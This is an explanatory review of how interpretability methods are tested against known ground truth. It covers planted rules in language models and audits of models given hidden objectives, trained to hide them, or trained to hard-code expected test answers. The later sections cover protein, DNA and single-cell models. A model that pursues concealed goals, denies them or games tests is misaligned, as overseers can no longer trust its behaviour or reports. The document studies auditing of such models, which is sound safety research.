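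The proof starts from the best predictor, which always guesses the more likely answer. If the probability of yes is p, this predictor's accuracy is ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p, and the accuracy rises by at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of these divergences is the mutual information, and because the square root is concave, averaging before taking the root can't lower the limit.

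The real gain can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose an investigator gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the tool moves this to 0.9 or 0.7 equally often. The investigator guesses "yes" either way, so accuracy stays at 80%, although the bound would allow a gain of almost 13 points. The bound also describes an ideal predictor, and GPT-5.1 may overlook available information.

### What the tools added

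The tools helped in quite different ways. One model's simple rule was to say yes to used cars. For a used white BMW, relevance patching (RelP), which computes attribution using modified gradients, gave the car's condition the highest score at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and colour last at 0.91. The SAE tool listed features described as programming concepts and artistic expression. When the team prompted the model with "yes, because", it added nothing, because it had learned no explanations.

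The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over all depths and scenarios.

| Help besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
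| Similarity to word embeddings | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself faithfully. The two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points over the baseline when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one. No other white-box tool beat the baseline by more than half a point. These other tools included the logit lens, which turns activations from the middle layers into word predictions, and circuit tracing, which maps how features lead from the input to the answer.

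Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Without explanations, the intervals for RelP and the baseline don't overlap, but those for plain gradients and the baseline do. But all the methods were tested on the same models and queries, so the differences are more reliable than they appear from the separate intervals.

A stronger baseline also used no information from inside the model. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, about the same as plain gradients, and with misleading explanations it almost matched RelP. The baseline relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, its result means better reasoning about the same ten answers could have produced much of the gain in accuracy.

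The case for gradients is stronger when it comes to identifying the fields the rule uses. Without explanations, RelP reached an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for the baseline. At depth 4, RelP led the baseline by 22.7 points in F1 but only 3.6 in accuracy. Knowing which four fields matter is not enough to predict the answers, because a tree of that depth has 15 tests, many with their own thresholds. It also has 16 paths. If inputs are spread evenly over them, ten random examples miss any given path with a probability of (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%, so the examples leave out about half of the paths on average.

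The team also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to improve on these methods. In 78 attempts, it gained only one or two points of accuracy over RelP and found no new source of information.

### What the scores depend on

To find out why most of the tools failed, *Pando* analyses the scores they gave to individual fields in 80 of the car models. A score can vary with which field it belongs to, the field's value, or whether the field is in the model's rule. Only the last of these helps an investigator. If a tool always gives price a 7 and colour a 2, whatever the rule is, its scores depend only on which field is being scored and contain no information about the decision.

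Whether a field was in the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores, and which field it was explained only 3.4%. For the logit lens, these figures were 2.3% and 46.8%. RelP's average score for colour was 1.8 when the rule ignored colour and 10.0 when the rule used it. The logit lens's average for colour rose only from −4.2 to −3.7, although its averages for different fields spanned more than eight points. The AUROC for separating fields in the rule from the others was above 0.79 on every field for both gradient methods and about 0.50, no better than guessing, for the SAE tools.

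The team concludes that gradients show what affects the model's decision, while the other tools mostly show what the model represents. A model that reads about a BMW will represent the BMW in its activations whether or not the brand affects its answer. But the design also suits gradients, because every relevant field appears as words in the prompt, and adding up the scores of those words gives a score for the field. A rule based on something the prompt never states, such as whether the user seems to be in a hurry, would be much harder to find this way.

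### What researchers know about such a model

The team can say with confidence which fields matter because it changed each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted a field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. The team does not know how the network reaches its answer, and does not claim that the models encode their rules as explicit decision trees.

As with the programs for XOR, different procedures can give identical answers. If a circuit-tracing tool reported that a model checks logging before oversight, nobody could tell whether that was right. *Pando* can therefore test claims about which inputs matter and how the model will behave, but not claims about which algorithm the model uses or where in the model it runs.

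### Hidden objectives and looser behaviours

Safety researchers often want to find something less exact than a decision tree, such as an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes how they planted such an aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote fictional documents about 52 errors made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. After Haiku had learned these supposed facts, Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal that it was doing so.

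Marks and colleagues wanted the model to have a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 habits. To check, they tested it on the five errors they had left out of this last step. The model exploited those and some new errors described only in the prompt. They define an objective by such consistent behaviour and don't require the model to represent it internally. They therefore needed an experiment to establish their ground truth, whereas a *Pando* rule is known before training starts.

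Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Marks and colleagues asked them to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself, and to list related behaviours. A report passed if it traced the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and named more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Result | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
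| 1 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | Passed | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | Passed | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Passed | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

The hours measure the time until a team discovered that the model knew about the fictional errors. Team 1 found an SAE feature that led to the fictional documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining data supplied to the teams. Team 3 made the discovery by prompting the model and searching the data for keywords. It never used the weights, so the main difference between it and Team 4 was access to the data. Marks and colleagues also found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's use of the SAE, although SAEs did better than the search on some other prompts. The four teams differed in size and background, so the game is weak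 evidence about which technique is best, but it does show that investigators can find a planted aim when the training data describe it explicitly.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour.

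The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target model then completed. SAEs gave little benefit on average but sometimes helped. In one set of runs on a model sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two of the black-box tools reached 15.

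This scoring is less strict than *Pando*'s, since it allows ten guesses and a language model decides what counts as a match. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd habits Llama already had, so the scoring can also be unfairly strict, giving an agent no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody planted.

### One behaviour, many recipes

Success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. Some models may also have been easier to audit because they showed their behaviour more strongly.

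Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2 and Gemma 3. The quirks were a belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They made 61 models using seven training recipes.

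Six of the recipes train a finished model further on example conversations, documents that mention the quirk indirectly, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, which are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each type of material is used with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, builds the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers originally used to train the model. This is closer to how an unwanted quirk might arise by accident.

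Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when its subject came up. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On other subjects, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because another language model could too often guess the quirk from ordinary answers.

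The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. One method, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It named the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% across the trained models, but only 10.8% on those made with integrated DPO. Szablewski and colleagues also made another 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3% on distilled models whose teachers had learned the quirk through training, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned it through DPO. The researchers suggest that the odd style of the original training data leaves traces in the teacher that the student doesn't inherit.

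No simple rule predicted which models' quirks would be hard to detect. Earlier work had found that adding unrelated text to the training data made quirks harder to detect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that adding this text clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made no real difference four times. The ranking of the recipes changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk.

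The correct answer was the same for every model with a given quirk, and the models behaved in almost the same way. They differed in how the network produced that behaviour, which the correct answer does not describe. A method's score on one such model therefore reflects how the model was trained as well as the method.

Hidden behaviours may be even harder to find in real models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that fine-tuning concentrates a planted behaviour in the weights. Its method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the strongest direction of the change, which is enough to isolate the behaviour. A behaviour that developed gradually over the whole of training might not be concentrated in this way, and there might be no earlier version of the model to compare. The best results in the experiments on cakes, food and submarines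 also generally depended on having a reference model.

### Whether failure in an easy setting counts

*Pando* accepts that its models are artificial and defends the test much as Gupta and colleagues defended InterpBench. It argues that failure is still informative because the setting is easy, so the results set a lower bound on how hard real auditing is.

As with InterpBench, though, the artificial model may not be easier for the method being tested. *Pando* used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma, so the SAEs may have had no feature for a rule the model learned later. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning should keep the model closer to the original, but when *Pando* tried this, the SAE tools still did no better than the baseline. SAEs trained on the altered models might still work. Casper and colleagues expect the trojans in their own benchmark to be easier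 to find than real faults, because the link between trigger and answer is so strong. But with only 12 trojans and a multiple-choice test, they consider it unclear how much a failure should count against a tool.

An investigation can also fail because of the investigator rather than the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE tool found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. This objection applies less to *Pando*, whose team measured the tools' scores directly and found that the SAE scores did not separate relevant from irrelevant fields.

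Failure on many kinds of model is fair evidence against a method, at least in the form tested, but success on one kind is much weaker evidence for it because the result may not hold on others. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

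## Scoring learned features against known biology

Planting a rule or a circuit in a model gives researchers an answer they can trust, but it makes the model artificial. For models trained on proteins and DNA, researchers can instead use existing biological knowledge as the reference. Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of these molecules do, and interpretability researchers can check whether a model's features match those records.

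### What protein and DNA models learn from

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists write a protein as a string of letters, and a protein language model treats each letter as a token. Developers train the model on millions of these strings by hiding some of the amino acids, typically 15% according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*, and having it fill them in.

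The network is trained without labels for a protein's shape or function. But if changing an amino acid would break a protein, related proteins usually have the same amino acid at that position. A network that predicts hidden amino acids well has to learn such patterns, and many of them reflect function.

DNA models work on a four-letter alphabet (A, C, G and T). Evo 2, built by the Arc Institute, was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can process up to a million letters at once.

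### What the records contain

The usual reference for proteins is Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that human curators have reviewed. It marks which amino acids form a binding site, where the protein attaches to another molecule, and which form an active site, where an enzyme carries out its reaction. It also marks domains, distinct units of a protein that are often hundreds of amino acids long.

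These labels come from several kinds of experiment. A crystal structure can show which amino acids touch a bound molecule. Researchers can confirm an active site by changing one amino acid and testing whether the enzyme still works. Motifs, which are short recurring patterns, take longer to identify because biologists have to find regions in different proteins that share a function and then align them to see which amino acids recur. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one specialist database had collected only about 350 motifs by 2025. Curators also copy many Swiss-Prot labels from well-studied proteins to similar ones, so not every label comes from an experiment on the protein it describes.

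For DNA, a common reference is the set of places where transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down, and each prefers its own short sequence pattern, or motif. In ChIP-seq, researchers fix proteins to the DNA, cut up the DNA, pull out one factor with an antibody and sequence the pieces attached to it. Regions where many pieces pile up are called peaks. A peak is much longer than a motif, so the binding sites in the UniBind database are located by searching the peak for the factor's motif. The exact position of a site within the measured peak is therefore partly calculated.

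### How InterPLM scores a feature

Several later projects adopted the scoring method from *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024). Simon and Zou used the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2, which has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers per layer. For each layer, they trained SAEs on five million proteins to rewrite those 320 numbers as 10,240 features.

They then ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model and scaled each feature so its highest value was 1. A label is either present or absent, so they had to decide when a feature counts as active. They tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8 and kept whichever gave the best F1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a feature with values 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 on four amino acids is active on the second and third.

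Simon and Zou compared the positions where each feature was active with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and also on the held-out half.

Feature 7653 shows why they didn't use the ordinary F1. It is active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a unit found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set has 45 of these enzymes, so the feature is active on 90 amino acids. All 90 lie inside a labelled domain, which gives a precision of 1. But the domains contain roughly 8,200 amino acids, so recall is only 0.011 and F1 is about 0.02, even though the feature detects every domain with no false positives.

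They therefore counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

Precision = active amino acids inside the labelled domains / all active amino acids

Recall = labelled domains with at least one active amino acid / all labelled domains

Feature 7653 finds all 45 domains, so its recall rises to 1, and so does its F1.

The change is reasonable, but it makes the test lenient. With a recall of 1, F1 is 2P/(1 + P), which passes 0.5 once the precision P exceeds one third. A feature can therefore match a concept even if nearly two thirds of the places where it is active are outside that concept. A feature active at random would also pass if the label covered more than a third of all amino acids, though few labels are that common.

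A count of matches shows that features are related to known concepts, but not that each concept is the right description of its feature. For example, three features match the label for one kind of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first responds specifically to barrels of that kind, while the other two respond to beta barrels in general. If the lowest-scoring feature finds every labelled barrel, its precision is 0.44. "Beta barrel" would describe it better than the label it matched.

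### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou scored ESM-2's own neurons the same way. As a control, they also shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned, and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| Scored against Swiss-Prot | Number per layer | Matched a concept | Different concepts matched |
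|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE features, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou matched 2,548 features but only 46 neurons to concepts, and they consider this gap strong evidence that ESM-2 stores its concepts in superposition. The raw counts exaggerate the gap, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The share that matched a concept was 25% for features and 14% for neurons. The range of concepts is more persuasive, since the features covered almost ten times as many as the neurons did. But the SAEs had an advantage in that comparison too, because the researchers trained 20 for each layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot.

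A more serious worry is that the matches might not reflect anything ESM-2 learned. Comparing 10,240 features with 433 concepts at five thresholds makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, so some features might match by chance. An SAE might also find biological patterns in the protein sequences themselves, whatever network processed them. In either case, the shuffled model should have produced matches too. It produced none, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

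The shuffled model did produce hundreds of features tied to single amino acids, such as glycine. Even a scrambled network receives a different input for each amino acid, and an SAE can recover that difference, so a feature that detects glycine is not evidence that a model has learned any biology. Some of these features could have been mistaken for detectors of more complex structures. For example, a cysteine feature is active on every disulfide bond, because these bonds join two cysteines. But it is also active on every unbonded cysteine, and no such feature scored high enough to count.

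The control doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the matched features to make its predictions. To test this for a few of them, Simon and Zou changed the features' values. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features follow this pattern. The researchers took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they turned up the three features on the glycine alone, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Turning up features that respond to glycine in general did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the three features affect predictions, but the test covered only one simple pattern in a few short sequences.

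Laboratory measurements offer a harder test than labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with features that had matched an annotation. Mutations that weakened such a feature at more positions also tended to reduce the protein's function more. A database label couldn't have predicted these differences because it is the same for every mutant.

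### Pairs of amino acids

Co-folding models, which predict the structure of several molecules together, also store numbers for every pair of amino acids. A standard SAE handles these poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the protein's length. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) developed *PairSAE* for one such model, Boltz-2. *PairSAE* first summarises how each amino acid interacts with the others, then learns one set of features to rebuild both the single and the pair representations.

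They scored these features against UniProt's labels twice, once counting recall by token and once by whole complex (a protein and the molecules bound to it). The table gives the percentage of concepts for which some feature or neuron reached an F1 of at least 0.5.

| Source | Recall by token | Recall by complex |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE, layer 33 | 29.1 | 53.2 |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0 | 49.6 |
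| ESM-2 neurons | 0.8 | 19.7 |

The better PairSAE matches 36 times as many concepts as the neurons do when recall is counted by token, but less than three times as many when it is counted by complex. The neurons also come from a different model, which takes only the sequence as input, so some of PairSAE's lead may be due to Boltz-2.

Migliorini and colleagues also used the features to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a molecule binds. A simple regression on 291 of the 16,384 features explained about half of the variation. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the bound molecule rather than the protein, and UniProt has almost no labels for those, so it is of little use for checking them.

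### Labels written by GPT-5

ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 from the non-profit Biohub, comes with feature dictionaries of several sizes. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes the one Biohub has studied most, an SAE with 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active on each amino acid. Biohub used it to build an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins. Every feature has a description, which a group of GPT-5 agents wrote, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to catalysis, among other categories.

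GPT-5 wrote each of these descriptions to fit a feature, so each one is a claim that still needs checking. A feature can fail to match the Swiss-Prot labels in *InterPLM*, however, because curators wrote those labels without seeing any feature.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the features predict what an enzyme does. They collected 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes, trained a simple classifier on 80% of the enzymes and tested it on the rest. As a baseline, they used BLASTp, a standard tool, to find the most similar known protein and copied that protein's class.

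| Method | Correct class, % |
|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments of the sequence | 57.3 |
| ESMC features, active or not | 78.9 |
| BLASTp | 80.5 |
| ESMC features, active or not, plus their strengths | 85.6 |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 12.6% of the test enzymes, and these count as errors in its score. On those enzymes, the classifier using yes-or-no versions of the features had the right class among its top five guesses 62.1% of the time, so the features carry information about function. But both baselines use only the sequence, so the comparison can't show what the SAE adds to ESMC's ordinary activations. It also doesn't test GPT-5's 16,384 descriptions, because the classifier doesn't use them.

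Another approach uses the annotations during training. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that single SAE features often mix several biological concepts, and in *ProtSAE* they use known concepts to guide what the features learn. This may well produce cleaner features, but it also makes the annotations a less independent reference, because the features are trained partly to match them.

### Features in a DNA model

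*Interpreting Evo 2*, published in February 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the same approach to DNA. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute to train SAEs on Evo 2 and used *InterPLM*'s version of F1 to compare the features with known biology. Some features mark stretches of DNA that encode proteins, and others mark viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterial genome. More surprisingly, some follow the helices and sheets into which a protein folds, even though Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences.

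Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. That is a sensible way to look for interesting features, and the published examples show that Evo 2 has some that correspond to known biology. But because Goodfire chose the layer this way, the examples are a poor basis for estimating how often an SAE finds such features.

### A benchmark on transcription factors

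Papers in this field commonly rely on selected examples. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods in genomics. They found that 86% used only one method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and most reported one to three successes. The language model's readings agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time.

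To see what this practice might hide, Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on three DNA models. They trained the models to predict whether a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, using peaks from the ENCODE project. The training set had about 289,000 sequences, and they held out chromosome 9 for testing. They took the motif's position from UniBind.

They chose five factors for different reasons. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict their binding from the mix of letters without recognising the motif. GATA1's motif is only about six letters long, which tests whether a method can locate something so short.

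The methods often gave conflicting results for the same prediction. Each method scores every position in the sequence, and the average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.373, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For one pair it was −0.021, so their rankings were essentially unrelated. Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's 20 most important positions. The closest pair shared about 13 of the 20 on average. They describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but their overlap score of 0.494 divides the shared positions by all the positions on either list.

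A method's score against UniBind is the fraction of the motif covered by the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution. If a ten-letter motif occupies positions 101 to 110 and that stretch occupies 105 to 114, the score is 0.6. These are the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Factor | Model's accuracy, % | Overlap with the known motif |
|---|---|---|
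| CTCF | 95.0 | Median above 0.5 for all methods |
| GATA1 | 94.1 | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4, one near 0 |
| MAX | 88.5 | Medians of 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2 | Mostly near 0 |
| TBP | 85.3 | Mostly near 0 |

A researcher could still have found a convincing example for most of these factors. Zhou and colleagues show one sequence where a method's scores peak exactly on the motif and another where they miss it completely, but misses were far more common for most factors.

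The poor result for MAX is odd because Zhou and colleagues chose it as a case that any valid method must get right. It may never have been an easy case, since they describe its motif as long, but the core that MAX recognises is only six letters, CACGTG. One of the other models, DNABERT-2, predicted MAX binding with only 58.7% accuracy, so it may not have learned the motif, in which case an attribution method would probably struggle to find it.

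Low overlap could be the fault of either the method or the model, so the benchmark also includes a test that doesn't rely on known biology. It masks positions in order of importance and records how quickly the model's prediction falls. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction barely fell until most of the sequence was masked, whichever method ranked the positions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drives these predictions. But the model may rely on the overall mix of letters, in which case no short stretch matters much and even a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly.

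### Validation on the model of clinical trials

Zhou and colleagues propose guidelines for validating explanations, modeled on clinical trials for drugs. These trials have a design fixed in advance and must report harmful effects as well as successes. The guidelines come in three levels, according to how much effort they require.

The first level, which they consider mandatory, requires at least three methods of different types and a comparison with random scores. Researchers should also decide what counts as a success before they look at the explanations, and report results for the whole test set. The second level adds masking tests, with random masking as the baseline, and checks under varied conditions, such as DNA with different proportions of each base.

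Under the guidelines, researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree at the first level, because the explanations are probably unreliable. The guidelines set no threshold for strong disagreement, and the benchmark suggests that one would be hard to choose. The methods' rankings correlated weakly even for CTCF, where all five did fairly well at finding the motif, so a strict version of the rule would have rejected those explanations too.

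The third level is laboratory work. Researchers should pick the sites to test at random from the whole range of scores, including those scored as unimportant, and register the list before the experiment. They should publish every result, including failures. Only 2.81% of the papers in the survey checked their explanations with a laboratory experiment.

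## When a match with biology does not describe the model

When a feature matches a biological record, this shows that the model contains that information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital might also store their blood type. One of its features could then match the blood bank's records perfectly and have no effect on the predictions.

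The agreement can also mislead because a score may match a database only because both are related to something simpler. Both problems arise with models of single cells, whose attention heads researchers have used to map which genes control which.

### Gene regulation and two ways to check it

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but they differ in how strongly they express each one, meaning how much RNA they make from it. Much of this difference comes from transcription factors, which turn genes up or down. The genes that a factor controls are its targets, and the links between factors and their targets form a gene regulatory network.

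Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. It readily shows which genes rise and fall together (co-expression), but not which gene controls which. For example, if one factor turns on genes B and C, they will rise and fall together although neither controls the other.

TRRUST, one reference for regulation, is a curated database of 8,427 pairs of a transcription factor and a target gene. For 58% of the pairs, it also records whether the factor activates or represses the target, which takes fairly direct experimental evidence to establish. Some of the other pairs may originally have been inferred from co-expression.

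CRISPRi experiments, a form of CRISPR experiment, provide a second reference. Researchers silence one gene and measure which others change. The largest dataset used here covers 2,024 silenced genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a line of leukaemia cells. These experiments show real effects, but many are indirect. Silencing a factor may change one target, which then changes ten other genes.

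### A match that looks convincing

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on tens of millions of cells. They treat each gene as a token, and their attention heads assign a weight to every pair of genes. The argument for reading a regulatory network from these weights is that if a model has learned that gene A controls gene B, the weight between them should be high.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea with 37 analyses. Kendiukhov also wrote the companion papers discussed below. All are preprints, so other researchers need to confirm the results.

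Attention in Geneformer's layer 15 matched TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the plain correlation between two genes' expression. After Kendiukhov allowed for how similarly the two genes in a pair are expressed, 97% of attention's association with TRRUST remained. On these results alone, a researcher would probably report that Geneformer's late layers represent gene regulation.

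### Simple baselines and added value

The first of five families of tests compares attention with properties of single genes, which anyone can calculate without a model. For each of 280 silenced genes in K562, Kendiukhov used attention to rank the other genes and checked how well the ranking predicted which ones changed. The attention came from layer 13, which he had chosen beforehand using brain data. Attention had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for correlation.

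Three properties of single genes did better: how much a gene's expression varies between cells, its average level, and how often the measurement detects no expression. Each alone scored between 0.81 and 0.88. But variance ranks genes the same way whichever gene the researchers silence, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It probably does well because some genes change easily after almost any disturbance.

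A weaker predictor can still be useful if it contains information that the better ones lack, and the second family of tests checks for this. Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs, each made up of a silenced gene and another gene that might have changed. The three gene properties together reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. He also tried a more flexible model and held out the target genes as well as the silenced ones, but attention still added almost nothing.

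This is strong evidence that attention does not help predict the effects of silencing a gene in these cells. It is weaker evidence about direct regulation, because a method could find every direct target and still miss most of the genes that change indirectly.

### Removing the confounds

A confound is something related to both the score and the reference, which can make the two agree without any direct link between them. In the third family of tests, Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from the properties of single genes and kept only the part that those properties didn't explain. Attention's AUROC against TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about three quarters of its margin above chance (0.5). Correlation's AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

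He also matched each gene that changed after a silencing with five that didn't change but had a similar average, variance and detection rate. In this comparison, attention scored 0.609, so a little of its signal remained. But again, adding attention to the gene properties didn't improve the predictions.

Attention kept 97% of its match after a control for the similarity between two genes' expression, but only a quarter after a control for the properties of each gene separately. This could happen if attention gives a high score to any pair that includes a highly variable gene, and biologists have recorded more targets among such genes. Attention would then match TRRUST for a reason that a control for co-expression would not reveal.

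The paper's title is slightly misleading when it attributes the signal to co-expression, because the supplement identifies the properties of single genes as the main confound. According to the supplement, attention does contain real biological structure, including some related to regulation, but this structure adds nothing to the prediction of silencing effects.

### Switching off the heads that match

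The tests so far concern what attention scores contain. To test whether Geneformer uses the heads that look regulatory, Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST and switched off the best matches. The table shows the AUROC for predicting which genes changed.

| Heads switched off | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Best 5 | 0.704 |
| Best 10 | 0.704 |
| Best 20 | 0.703 |
| Best 50 | 0.701 |
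| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Switching off the best-matching heads never caused a statistically significant change, while switching off 20 random heads caused a significant loss. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But the loss was only 0.007, and switching off 50 random heads caused no significant loss (p = 0.35), so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were picked.

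A null result from an ablation is informative only if the ablation changed the model's computation. Removing a head proves little if its output was already close to zero. Kendiukhov measured how much six related interventions changed Geneformer's activations and outputs, and all six had a measurable effect. One intervention, which made the ten heads that best match TRRUST attend equally to every gene, changed the output 23 times as much as it did when applied to ten random heads.

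A more serious problem is that the AUROC in these tests comes from attention scores, apparently those of layer 13, and not from the model's own predictions. Kendiukhov reports that the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed every head in layer 14, and again when he set the MLP output to zero in layer 15 or in layers 13 to 15. He counts the MLP results as further evidence that no part of the model holds a concentrated regulatory signal. But if the scores do come from layer 13, none of these ablations could have changed the AUROC, because a transformer runs its layers in order and each ablation comes after layer 13's attention.

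The same flaw may explain the result of the comparison with random heads. The match with TRRUST is strongest in the late layers, so many of the best-matching heads are probably in those layers, and removing them could have little or no effect on layer 13. A random set of heads would include more from the early layers. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about what Geneformer uses. A better test would compare the model's own predictions for a silenced gene before and after removing the heads.

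### A contrary result in retinal cells

The last family repeats the tests in other cells and with another kind of experiment. When researchers turned genes up in K562 instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. In RPE1, a line of cells from the retina, attention did clearly better than correlation. The RPE1 test was also much larger than the one in K562, with 1,167 silenced genes, and on its own it would suggest that attention had captured some regulation.

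Kendiukhov then put RPE1 through the same checks for confounds.

| Predicting which genes change after silencing (AUROC) | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention, matched genes only | 0.609 | 0.568 |
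| Correlation, matched genes only | 0.574 | 0.561 |

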